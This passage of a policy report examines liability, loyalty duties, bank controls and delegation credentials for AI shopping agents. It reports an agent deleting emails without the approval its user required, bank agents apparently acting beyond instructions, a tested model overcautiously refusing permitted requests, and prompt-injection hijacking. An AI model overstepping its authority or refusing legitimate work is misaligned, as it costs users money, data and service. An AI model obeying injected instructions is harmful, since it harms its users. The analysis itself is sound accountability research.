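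*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) describes the same conflict in Europe. Busch wrote it for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies; Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series. The EU's Digital Markets Act already bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. An agent's choice is harder to check than a ranking, which the shopper can at least scroll down. Busch suggests that the law may need to require "loyalty by design" and disclosure of any commercial relationship that could influence what the agent recommends or buys.

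Disclosure alone would probably achieve little. A notice helps someone who has time to read it and can switch to an alternative, but people use agents to avoid reading everything themselves. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want a duty that also covers companies' conduct. They would require companies to disclose referral fees and similar ties, stop steering the user in ways that materially undermine her interests, get informed consent before using her data for anything beyond her instructions, and get her approval before certain high-stakes actions.

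It is doubtful that courts would impose such a duty without a new law. Genasci Smith and colleagues think they would not, because agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly, and a user does not direct how a company runs its service. Consumer Reports, the American non-profit that tests products, is more hopeful about one design. Its *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* distinguishes an agent that logs in with the user's password from an "intermediary", a service that deals with shops under its own identity and holds only limited permissions from the user. The organisation behind an intermediary would legally be the user's agent. It could be responsible for what the software does, and might owe the user a duty to act competently.

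A provider could also accept the duty by contract. Greenwood notes that software companies serving law firms often agree to act as those firms' confidential agents, since lawyers might otherwise lose the legal privilege that protects their clients' communications. This shows that software companies can accept such limited duties when customers insist. But law firms can refuse to buy without them, while a private individual who wants an agent for shopping must accept the standard terms or go without.

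*Consumer Agents* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, traces the gap to the 1930s, when Congress strengthened the position of those who help workers and investors, through unions and heightened duties on investment advisers, but wrote consumer laws that dealt only with the buyer and the seller. The article proposes that lawmakers first remove the barriers that keep consumers' helpers out of markets, and then hold some of those helpers to a higher standard, such as a fiduciary duty (a strict legal duty to put another person's interests first).

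### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Senate combines these two steps. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced S. 5051, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, on 21 July 2026 as its only listed sponsor. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, but bills do not carry over from one Congress to the next. Unless this Congress passes the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, Warner will have to introduce it again.

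The details below come from the U.S. Senate discussion draft of June 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed the introduced version and describes the same main parts.

The bill regulates the "custodial user agent", software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform for her, in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. It may sell goods, run a social network, or offer financial or AI services. The bill gives each user of such a platform the right to appoint an agent to shop, post, manage her account and change her settings "on the same terms as a user". The platform must provide an interface for these agents on fair terms, although it can set security standards and charge for heavy traffic.

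In return, the agent must:

- keep the user's data reasonably private and secure
- avoid acting in ways that benefit the agent at her expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or depart from her directions or reasonable expectations
- use her data only as reasonably necessary for the service, and never for advertising, profiling or sale
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person
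- keep real-time records of its actions and give them to her on request
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with her express, specific and revocable permission

Neither a contract nor the user's consent can waive these duties. A provider also could not lower the user's "reasonable expectations" by stating in its terms that the agent favours partners. The disclaimers in Greenwood's survey would therefore lose much of their effect for agents the bill covers.

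If an agent ordered ten pairs of shoes, its user could use the records to show that she had asked for one. But the bill gives only her a right to the records, so a shop or a neighbour could not demand them under it. She may also direct the agent to delete them.

A provider must register with the FTC before its agents use the platforms' interfaces. The FTC may let it register by attesting to its own compliance. The FTC or a recognised certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. A certified provider is presumed to comply with the duties, but the FTC can rebut that presumption with evidence. To keep certifiers independent, the FTC may not recognise a certification body that is controlled by a single provider or large platform, or that gets most of its revenue from such a company.

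The 50-million threshold limits the obligations of agent providers as well as those of platforms. The bill's definition of a custodial user agent refers to large platforms, so the provider of an agent that deals only with small shops would owe none of the duties. It is less clear what the provider would owe if the agent deals with both. The duties cover the user's "electronic commerce decisions" without mentioning platforms, so a court might also apply them to a purchase from a small shop.

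The draft places the duties on the software, which nobody can sue, so it also requires the provider to take reasonable measures to keep its agents compliant. It attributes a "pattern or practice" of violations to the provider, but one bad purchase may not amount to a pattern.

The bill does not specify who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a room that costs far more than she expected. The bill does not divide that cost among the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider, or settle when an agent can bind its user. It gives her no right to sue, but she can complain to the FTC, which could seek fines that count each affected user as a separate violation. Existing law also lets the FTC ask a court for refunds when a company breaks one of its consumer protection rules, but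 the agency would have to decide that her case was worth bringing.

The draft comes closest to addressing losses in its plan for a working group of federal agencies. The group would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". The draft doesn't mention other private people.

### Can anyone check whether an agent is loyal?

The bill gives enforcement to a regulator partly because users cannot see disloyalty. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly argue that someone who unknowingly overpays by $25 will not sue, and would recover little if she did.

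A regulator would also face difficulties. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that current technology can produce reliable records of why an agent did something, as opposed to what it did. People also want several things from a purchase, such as a low price, good quality and decent working conditions, so if an agent picks a more expensive pair of shoes, the provider can reply that the agent judged that the user cared about durability. Goodman also notes that in 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, which makes an FTC register of approved agents more open to political pressure.

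Some of this can be tested. Greenwood wrote a contract with explicit duties of loyalty and care, gave it to GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, and ran 47 scenarios. An AI judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer cases. In a typical failure, the model was too cautious and declined a request that was within its authority. Only two of the consumer scenarios contained a usable conflict of interest, and the model passed both. Two cases are far too few to show that agents stay loyal under a contract, but they do show that a duty such as "no hidden commissions" can be turned into a pass-or-fail test, which a certification body would need. A regulator could also inspect the provider's contracts with sellers, where a commission is easier to see than in any record of the agent's reasoning.

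*AI Agents are not ready* raises a different objection. The law of agency assumes one agent for each principal, but trainers, hosts, developers and tool providers all shape what an AI agent does, so no single party owes the user loyalty. Lawmakers could choose one, and the obvious candidate is the company that contracts with the user, because it selects the other suppliers and can demand commitments from them. Genasci Smith and colleagues would also bind the developer of the underlying model, but only where an agent under its control acts with delegated authority. They would start with regulated fields such as health care and finance, so an agent that buys shoes would not be covered at first.

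Loyalty to the user can also conflict with other people's interests. For example, an agent might get its user a lower price by lying to a private seller about a rival offer. Kolt argues that agents should be loyal to wider social values as well as to their users, and that the law should allocate liability among those who design, operate and use them. The duties in Warner's bill are owed only to the user, so a neighbour whose phone number the agent gives away would have to rely on other law.

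More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain made a related proposal, to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to their users. The proposal shaped academic debate but never took hold in law, according to Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Product liability concerns safety. The law firm ZwillGen points out that a product can be safe, work as its maker intended and still sacrifice the user's interests to the maker's profit. The agent that bought the $450 item, for example, was not malfunctioning. A provider with no conflict of interest can still supply an agent that wipes a hard drive.

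Since 1985, the EU has had strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for damage from a defective product even if it was not careless. Lawyers long disputed whether software counted as a product. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 settles this by counting software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or on a company's servers, and its preamble expressly mentions AI systems. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. An agent already on sale before then remains under the old rules, but a later update that substantially modifies it counts as placing a new product on the market.

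Under the directive, anyone who suffers the damage can claim compensation, including people who never bought the agent or agreed to its terms, and the manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract. Both rules go further than most consumer law.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable uses, the effect of any ability to keep learning, and relevant cybersecurity requirements. A supplier does not make an unsafe agent safe by warning that "the agent can make mistakes".

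Proving a defect in an AI agent would often be hopeless without the provider's logs and test results. The directive therefore lets a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible ask the court to order disclosure. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It must presume a defect if:

- the provider fails to disclose the evidence
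- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use

If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that there was likely a defect, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The provider can rebut each of these presumptions.

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself.

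### Unwanted shoes and deleted files

If the agent orders ten pairs of shoes instead of one, the user loses money, but nobody is injured and her other belongings and her files are intact. The directive's preamble states that purely financial loss does not by itself trigger liability, so she has no claim under the directive, however badly the agent malfunctioned and however good her evidence. The same probably applies if an attacker hijacks the agent and empties her bank account.

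She might instead sue the provider for breach of contract. EU law requires digital services to match the contract and to work as consumers can reasonably expect. If the service doesn't, she can demand a repair, a price reduction or an end to the contract, but compensation for the unwanted shoes depends on national law. Busch finds that EU consumer law offers little specific guidance on whether the consumer, the provider or the seller bears the loss. He considers it an open question whether the rules on unauthorised payments and defective digital content protect consumers well enough.

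A user has a better case if the agent deletes her files. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount that in February 2026 an AI security researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails without waiting. If a company's commercial agent did the same to a user's private folder of family photographs, a court might well presume a defect, because deleting files after an instruction to wait looks like an obvious malfunction. The user would need to preserve her instruction and the agent's log, or make a plausible enough case for the court to order the provider to produce them.

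A third party's contribution does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if the product was also defective, so the provider of a defective agent could not reduce its liability by showing that an attacker had triggered the deletion by prompt injection. The dispute would be over whether the agent was defective. The provider could say that nobody has yet built an agent that resists every such attack, so users are not entitled to expect one. The user could reply that the weakness is well known, and that a careful design would have kept the agent from permanently deleting anything without confirmation. Her reply seems stronger for irreversible actions, because confirming them takes little effort.

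She may still receive little compensation. She can claim the cost of recovering the photographs, but if she has a backup or can restore them free of charge, she has suffered no material loss. Family photographs have almost no market value, and whether she gets anything for their sentimental value depends on national law. A freelancer who keeps client work in the lost folder can't claim for that work, because the directive excludes data used for any professional purpose. It excludes physical property only when the property is used exclusively for professional purposes.

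The table applies Warner's bill and the EU directive to the same incidents. It assumes that the bill covers the agent and that the provider is commercial.

| What the agent does | AI AGENT Act, as drafted | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Buys at $450 instead of $425 because the seller pays the provider | Breach | No claim, since the loss is purely financial |
| Orders ten pairs of shoes instead of one | Probably a breach, but no rule on who pays | No claim, since the loss is purely financial |
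| Deletes the only copy of private photographs | Probably a breach, but no rule on who pays | Claim, if the agent was defective |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | Probably a breach, but no rule on who pays | No claim, since the data are professional |
| Orders food containing an allergen that the user told it to avoid, and she falls ill | Probably a breach, but no rule on who pays | Claim for the injury, if the agent was defective |
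| Gives away a neighbour's phone number | No duty to the neighbour | No claim for loss of privacy alone |

### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to complement the Product Liability Directive. It covered claims based on fault, in which the victim must show that somebody acted carelessly. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, would have presumed that the defendant's carelessness caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

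The proposal left each country's law to determine which kinds of damage could be compensated, so it could have helped some victims of purely financial loss, depending on the country. French law compensates such losses fairly readily, while German negligence law generally does not.

The proposal would have added less for personal agents than its name suggests. A shopping agent is not normally a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule would not have applied, and the presumption would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the causal link. If the defendant had used AI for a personal, non-professional activity, the presumption would have applied only if she had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when she was required and able to do so. A person who asked an ordinary agent to buy shoes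 would seldom have met either condition. Without the proposal, victims of careless providers and careless users depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

### Higher prices and lost advertising

Providers that have to pay for mistakes will charge more. In the example at the start of the section, the increase was 80 cents a year, but real losses vary widely, and insurers would add a margin for rare, very large ones. Users who give clear instructions would also subsidise those who don't. The Product Liability Directive partly deals with this by allowing courts to reduce compensation when the victim's fault contributed to the damage.

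The higher price mostly spreads an existing cost across all users, instead of leaving the unlucky one to pay €80. A more serious worry is that providers would respond to liability by making agents too cautious. An agent that asks for confirmation at every step saves users no time, and the refusals in Greenwood's test suggest that models under strict duties can behave this way. Busch proposes a narrower safeguard that would require fresh human confirmation only above a certain value or for certain kinds of product.

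A duty of loyalty would most hurt providers that rely on advertising. Davis Wright Tremaine expects Warner's bill to push companies towards subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by businesses. People who cannot afford a subscription might then lose access to a free agent. However, according to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office, the bill allows user fees and contemplates advertising that does not rely on tracking the user. It would also permit affiliate links, which pay the provider a commission on a sale, as long as the agent does not put its own interests ahead of the consumer's.

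That last condition is hard to apply. If two shops sell the same shoes at the same price, a commission from one costs the user nothing. But a provider that earns commissions always has a reason to overlook shops that pay none, and the user can't see which shops the agent skipped.

A free agent may also cost more than it appears to. *Consumer Agents* cites research in which drip pricing, or revealing fees late in the checkout, raised spending on the ticket site StubHub by 21%. In another study, customers choosing among a single phone company's plans overpaid by 8% on average. A loyal agent that avoided even part of such losses could save many households enough to cover a modest subscription. It would save less for people who buy little, who are often least able to afford the fee.

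### Software with no seller

Both legal routes assume that some company supplies the agent. With self-hosted open-source software there may be none.

The Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The legislators did not want to discourage volunteers, who earn nothing from the software and could not insure against its failures. The exemption does not cover a company that sells a packaged version of OpenClaw or builds it into a paid service. That company is liable for defects in the whole product, including the volunteers' code. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

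The directive does not make the self-hosting user liable either. It counts people who make a product for their own use as manufacturers, but liability requires that someone placed the product on the market or first used it commercially. Our shoe buyer does neither when she installs OpenClaw on her laptop.

That leaves the company that sells access to the model. Its service is also a product because it is commercial software. But a model that returns a command to delete a file may be working as it should, since deleting files is a normal task. The defect may lie in the open-source program that ran the command without asking. The model company could also argue that it never saw the user's settings and did not choose her add-ons. A claimant would have a stronger case if the model had plainly ignored an instruction to wait.

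Warner's draft instead counts a user who runs an agent for herself as a custodial user agent provider. She would have to register with the FTC before her agent could use the platforms' interfaces, and in theory she would owe the duty of loyalty to herself. Registration would at least identify her to the platforms and the FTC, but it would not ensure that she could pay for serious harm. A stranger injured by her agent would still have to sue her under ordinary negligence law.

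## The view that banks, card networks and shops should control access

Even a self-hosted agent with no company behind it usually has to go through a shop, a card network and a bank to spend money. On this view, those firms should decide which agents to accept and on what conditions. They can stop a bad payment before the money leaves, whichever agent the user has chosen, while a court can only move the loss to someone else months later.

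Banks already screen card payments to stop thieves. When a shop charges the shoe buyer's card, her bank compares the request with her past spending and with known patterns of fraud, and answers within seconds. If a charge for four laptops comes from another country, the bank can decline it or ask her to confirm it on her phone, even without knowing that an agent placed the order.

Banks are also easier to supervise than users, because a regulator can inspect a few hundred banks but not the laptops of everyone who runs OpenClaw. And a bank that wrongly approves a payment can afford a refund that would ruin most users.

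| Firm | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The user's bank | The shop, the amount and her past payments | A login, a transfer or a card payment |
| The card network | Payments across many banks and shops | Shops and payment services that break its rules |
| The shop | The items, the delivery address and the visitor's behaviour on the site | An order, until the goods leave |

None of these firms sees what the user told her agent. Her bank receives a request for €300 from a shoe shop, usually without a list of the items, so it cannot tell whether she asked for boots or her agent ignored a €120 limit. The controls therefore work better against theft than against an agent's bad judgement. According to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026), American Express is trying to address this with an "Intent Intelligence Framework", which is meant to check each purchase against the customer's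 preferences and limits before the agent pays.

### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB published a joint report on shopping agents. The banks wrote that customers were enthusiastic about the technology but that it was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to a Reuters account in The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Customers feared that an agent would buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose their money to a scam, and did not know who would help them if it did.

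The banks singled out some agents that ask for customers' card details and type them straight into websites, which can expose the details to theft. They also singled out others that may steer customers towards payment methods that protect them less well than cards do.

They planned to propose that agents disclose their involvement in a transaction, that companies explain better how agents make decisions, and that the industry adopt safeguards for customer data. They did not ask for a ban, and they wanted shoppers and merchants to be free to choose among AI shopping services. They also wanted those services to work with each other.

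### Agents inside bank accounts

Three weeks later the discussion had moved from checkouts to bank accounts. On an earnings call on 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. Its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said it was blocking some services that use customers' shared logins to let agents move money (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). He called that method insecure, and the bank said it was working on a safer one.

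On 22 October the news site Axios published a broader report, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), which said that major US banks were detecting "unauthorized" third-party agents in customers' accounts. The word "unauthorized" is misleading, because in most of these cases the customer had given the agent her login but the bank had not approved the agent. Most banks require customers to log in themselves. Some agents had also contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

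Most of this information came from unnamed people, and Reuters said it could not immediately verify the detections. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". That statement does not rule out the more ordinary case of a customer sharing a password with an agent.

The claim that agents exceeded their instructions has the weakest support. Mills's sources also said that many banks cannot tell whether an agent was following a user's instructions. A transfer that the bank thinks an agent made on its own may be what the customer asked for.

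The evidence that banks restricted agents is better, at least for JPMorgan, whose executives said so publicly. According to Mills, Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking third-party agents, and Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. She named Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, but not among those restricting access. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that by 13 November JPMorgan was also blocking agents from shopping with credit cards customers had given them.

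On 18 November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reported that she declined to name the other companies or the banks her office had contacted.

Much may depend on what investigators mean by "rogue". An agent that breaks into an account is easier to call an intruder than one that logs in with a password its user supplied, even if the latter then does something the user did not want.

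### Why a shared password hides the agent

A bank cannot see who is using its website. It checks a password, and perhaps a code sent to the customer's phone, then gives the browser a session file that identifies the customer for the rest of the visit. An agent that supplies the same password and code gets the same kind of file, so the bank treats the agent's requests as the customer's.

Banks can look for other signs that a customer is using an agent. An agent hosted by a company may connect from a data centre, on a device the bank has never seen, and move through pages faster than a person would. Those signs are fainter when the agent works in the customer's own browser, on her laptop and home connection. If the bank does detect software, it still has to work out who sent it. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell an agent the customer had authorised from one that had gained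 access some other way.

Sharing a password also gives the agent more power than most tasks need. If a customer shares hers so that the agent can check her balance, the agent could empty the account as well.

A read-only connection is safer. Typically, the customer logs in at the bank herself, and the bank issues the program a separate key that lets it view the account but not move money. An agent therefore cannot use the key to pay for purchases. The bank can recognise the key and cancel it without locking the customer out. Banks already allow read-only access for budgeting apps such as Quicken, and Mills reported that most banks had authorised it for agents or were moving that way.

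### Amazon v. Perplexity

Shops have tried to keep agents out with lawsuits as well as software. The leading US case concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its assistant can find products and start purchases on Amazon for a user who has logged in. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this.

Browsers normally identify themselves to each site with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar Californian law, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts.

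Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a company then violates the CFAA if it keeps accessing the platform after a cease-and-desist letter. A district judge relied on the case in March 2026 to bar the assistant from Amazon while the lawsuit continued. The Ninth Circuit suspended that order later the same month and overturned it on 4 August.

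The appeals court concluded that it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person". They also feared that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser. The court did not decide whether the user's permission outweighs the site's refusal.

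Amazon can therefore still forbid agents in its terms, and a user who breaks those terms may be sued for breach of contract. The judges wrote that they did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. They might have ruled differently if Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon directly, as the servers of provider-hosted agents often do. The decision gives companies a reason to build agents that work from the user's device, where shops find them hardest to recognise.

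It may also leave users more exposed. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), asks whether Amazon could now sue users, since the court held that they were the ones who accessed its site. He also points to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As he understands the facts, RMG supplied brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and helped them run it. Amazon might likewise win against Perplexity on other legal grounds.

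Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling dealt only with the temporary ban, so the lawsuit continues. Constantin (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, that Amazon, citing evidence from servers, was accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If that evidence shows direct contact between Perplexity's servers and Amazon's, it would undercut the main reason for the ruling. Amazon had meanwhile blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store.

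### Who covers the loss

A firm that is accountable for what agents do has to pay for some of their mistakes, but so far most banks have claimed only the power to block agents. JPMorgan's executives said on the October call that customers could be liable if an agent with their credentials did something unwanted. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a US trade group, argues that the federal cap on losses from unauthorised transfers may not apply when a customer has handed over her card or login. That depends on what the law counts as authorised. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes customers' current legal protections as "murky".

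This weakens the case for giving banks control. A bank that bears none of the losses has little reason to spend money on telling good agents from bad ones. It can block both, or let both in and leave the customer to pay.

American Express has gone further than most by offering cardholders protection for purchases made by agents. It is well placed to do so because it issues cards and runs its own network, so it deals with both the cardholder and the shop. Its chief executive, Stephen Squeri, has told shareholders that agentic commerce will spread widely only if firms manage identity, authorisation, fraud and liability, according to American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table*.

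The value of such a promise depends on its terms. A narrow one might cover only agents that the card company has approved, which would leave out nearly everyone who runs OpenClaw. It might cover an order for ten pairs of shoes instead of one, but not a pair in a colour the cardholder dislikes. The cardholder might have to prove what she told the agent, which is difficult if she spoke to it or kept no log. If the card company recovers each refund from the shop, the shop pays for a mistake it could not have prevented.

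American Express has also limited how often it would need to pay. Its first integration with an outside agent is ChatGPT Wallet, which it and OpenAI extended in December 2026 to eligible US subscribers of ChatGPT Plus. The agent searches for products and prepares the order, but the user checks the final cart and confirms each purchase (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*). A user who reads the cart will notice a mistaken order for ten pairs of shoes, but she has to read it every time, which is part of the work she wanted to delegate.

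### Safety and self-interest

Amazon and the banks may have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Perplexity says that Amazon sued to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Mondaq. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable shoes skips the sponsored pairs listed above them, and Amazon also sells through its own shopping agent. The consultancy Bain expects heavy pressure on banks' profits if Google and Apple become the usual way to shop with agents (*Agentic AI Commerce Hinges on Consumer Trust*).

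The safety concerns can still be sincere. The malware that the Dutch authority described in OpenClaw add-ons gives a bank good reason to keep unknown agents away from its customers' savings. Its motives are better judged by whether it publishes conditions that an outside agent can meet and holds its own agent to the same ones. The right to delegate in Warner's AI AGENT Act would push the largest platforms towards doing this.

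Blocks also take choices away from careful users. The Ninth Circuit overturned the ban on Comet's assistant, saying the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). It is also unclear whether shoppers want banks to choose for them. PYMNTS's *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy* reports that, among people open to using generative AI, nearly one in five would most trust an autonomous agent from a card issuer, and just over one in four would most trust one from a digital wallet provider. But the question was about who should supply the agent, and people might still want their bank to police agents that others supply.

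A blanket ban can also make agents harder to control, because it blocks agents that identify themselves but may miss those that pose as their users. If banks and shops want agents to identify themselves, they have to let some of those agents buy things.

### Harm that involves no payment

An agent can do serious damage without involving a bank, card network or shop. It can give away a neighbour's phone number, delete an inbox or publish an attack on a software maintainer. Email services and social networks could block some of this, as they already block spam, but a message that contains a neighbour's number looks much like any other. If a self-hosted agent deletes files on the user's own laptop, none of these companies is involved.

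Some payments also fall outside these controls. A thief can use a hijacked agent to ask the user's friends for a loan, and a friend who believes the message will send the money from his own account. His bank may warn him about an unfamiliar recipient, but it cannot tell that an agent wrote the request. An agent that holds cryptocurrency can pay a stranger without using a bank.

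## The view that technical controls can do most of the work: identity and proof of authority

A technical control can stop a bad purchase before anyone has to argue over who pays. Suppose the shoe buyer limits her agent to €120 and the shop's software can check that limit. The shop then refuses the order for €300 boots, so she, the agent provider and the bank have no loss to divide.

Such a check also works across borders. A court in Lisbon may have no power over an agent provider in California, but a Lisbon shop can verify the provider's digital signature in a fraction of a second. The check works for self-hosted agents that regulators cannot inspect, too, because the shop can ask each one for proof before selling it anything.

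Controls outside the agent keep working when the model fails. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model to follow instructions to driver education, and systems outside the agent to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. Roads need both because trained drivers still make mistakes. Agents may need the outside systems even more than drivers do, since developers have found no complete defence against prompt injection. If an agent's credentials only let it read a calendar, a hijacker cannot use them to empty a bank account.

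Many of these controls help only if other parties use them too. Chan and colleagues point out that an ID for an agent is useful only where others recognise it, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's actions helps its user even if nobody else adopts it.

Spending limits, signed mandates and logs restrict or record what an agent does. They depend on more basic controls that show who the agent acts for.

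### Which software, for whom, and what it may do

A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know which software sent it, whom the software acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, an introduction for developers, lists much the same three questions for merchants.

Identifying the agent, identifying its user and confirming what the user authorised are separate problems. A shop may be certain that an order came from ChatGPT without knowing which of ChatGPT's millions of users sent it. Even if the shop knows the user, it may not know that she asked the agent only for a price.

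### Access tokens and yesterday's permission

Most apps that act on someone's account use a standard called OAuth 2.0. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. In outline, it works like this:

1. The calendar sends the traveller to the airline's login page with a list of the permissions it wants.
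2. She logs in there and approves the list, so the calendar never sees her password.
3. The airline gives the calendar an access token, a string of characters that stands for those permissions.
4. The calendar sends the token with each request, and the airline checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

The designers wanted access to continue while the user was offline. A token may expire within hours, but the app can usually get a new one without asking her again. This suits a calendar app that checks for flight changes every morning.

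It suits a shopping agent less well. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who tells her agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway, using an access token she approved weeks earlier that permits checkout. The retailer sees a valid token but not her instruction, which never left the agent provider's systems, so it completes the sale.

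The shop could offer a separate permission for searching without buying. But a shop defines its permissions in advance for all users, while a user's instructions change from one task to the next. She may want a search on Monday, a purchase under €120 on Tuesday, and a purchase on Wednesday only if the shoes come in blue. OAuth would need an extension to express such limits, and the shop would need software that can interpret them.

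Tokens also provide little information about an agent's wider behaviour. Each token works at only one service, so it cannot be used to identify the agent ordering shoes at one shop as the one that placed fifty false orders at another. Chan and colleagues note that a token also cannot link an agent to the sub-agents it creates to do parts of its work.

### Credentials for the user, the agent and the permission

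South and colleagues propose to extend the login systems that people already use. Their starting point is OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth in which a company such as Google confirms a user's identity to other websites. They would have each agent act with three signed credentials:

- The **user's ID token** identifies the person. The login provider signs it, as it does today.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the particular agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
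- The **delegation token** states what this agent may do for this user and until when. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens so that nobody can attach it to a different person or agent.

The delegation token is a digitally signed record of who authorised which agent to do what, within what limits and until when. In the shirt example, it might let the agent search for the next 15 minutes but not buy anything. If the agent tried to order a shirt, the retailer would check the user's signature, the expiry time and the limits, and refuse the order even though her account allows purchases.

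Most users will not write such rules themselves. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's request into a structured rule, which the user reviews and corrects before ordinary software enforces it. The rules would mainly restrict which accounts, files and payment methods the agent can use, because software can list those exactly. For example, software can enforce "only this prepaid card, only at these two shops", but not "buy sensible shoes".

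Translating the user's request into a rule is the weak step, because the model may misread the request and the user may approve the mistake without noticing. An attacker could also use prompt injection to get a broader rule than she intended. If the system asks her to approve too many things, she will probably stop reading them.

The proposal also has a legal use. South and colleagues compare it to the agreed security procedure in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which can protect a user if the shop skips the check. But if a translation error made her token allow €300, the procedure would help the shop instead.

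*Provable Authority* (2026) addresses the problem of old permissions more directly. It proposes checking an agent's authority again each time it acts, against an organisation's current record of who may do what, and then issuing a credential that works only once. A company can maintain such a record, but a household has none, so the agent provider would probably have to keep one for each user.

### A tail number for software

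Researchers have also proposed giving agents IDs that would identify them wherever they operate. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argued that a unique identifier could link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggested that an ID could contain an identifier for a single instance, meaning one running copy of an agent with its own user, memory and tools. The ID could also include facts about the instance, such as past incidents or which other instances created it. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to find maintenance records for that aircraft and its parts.

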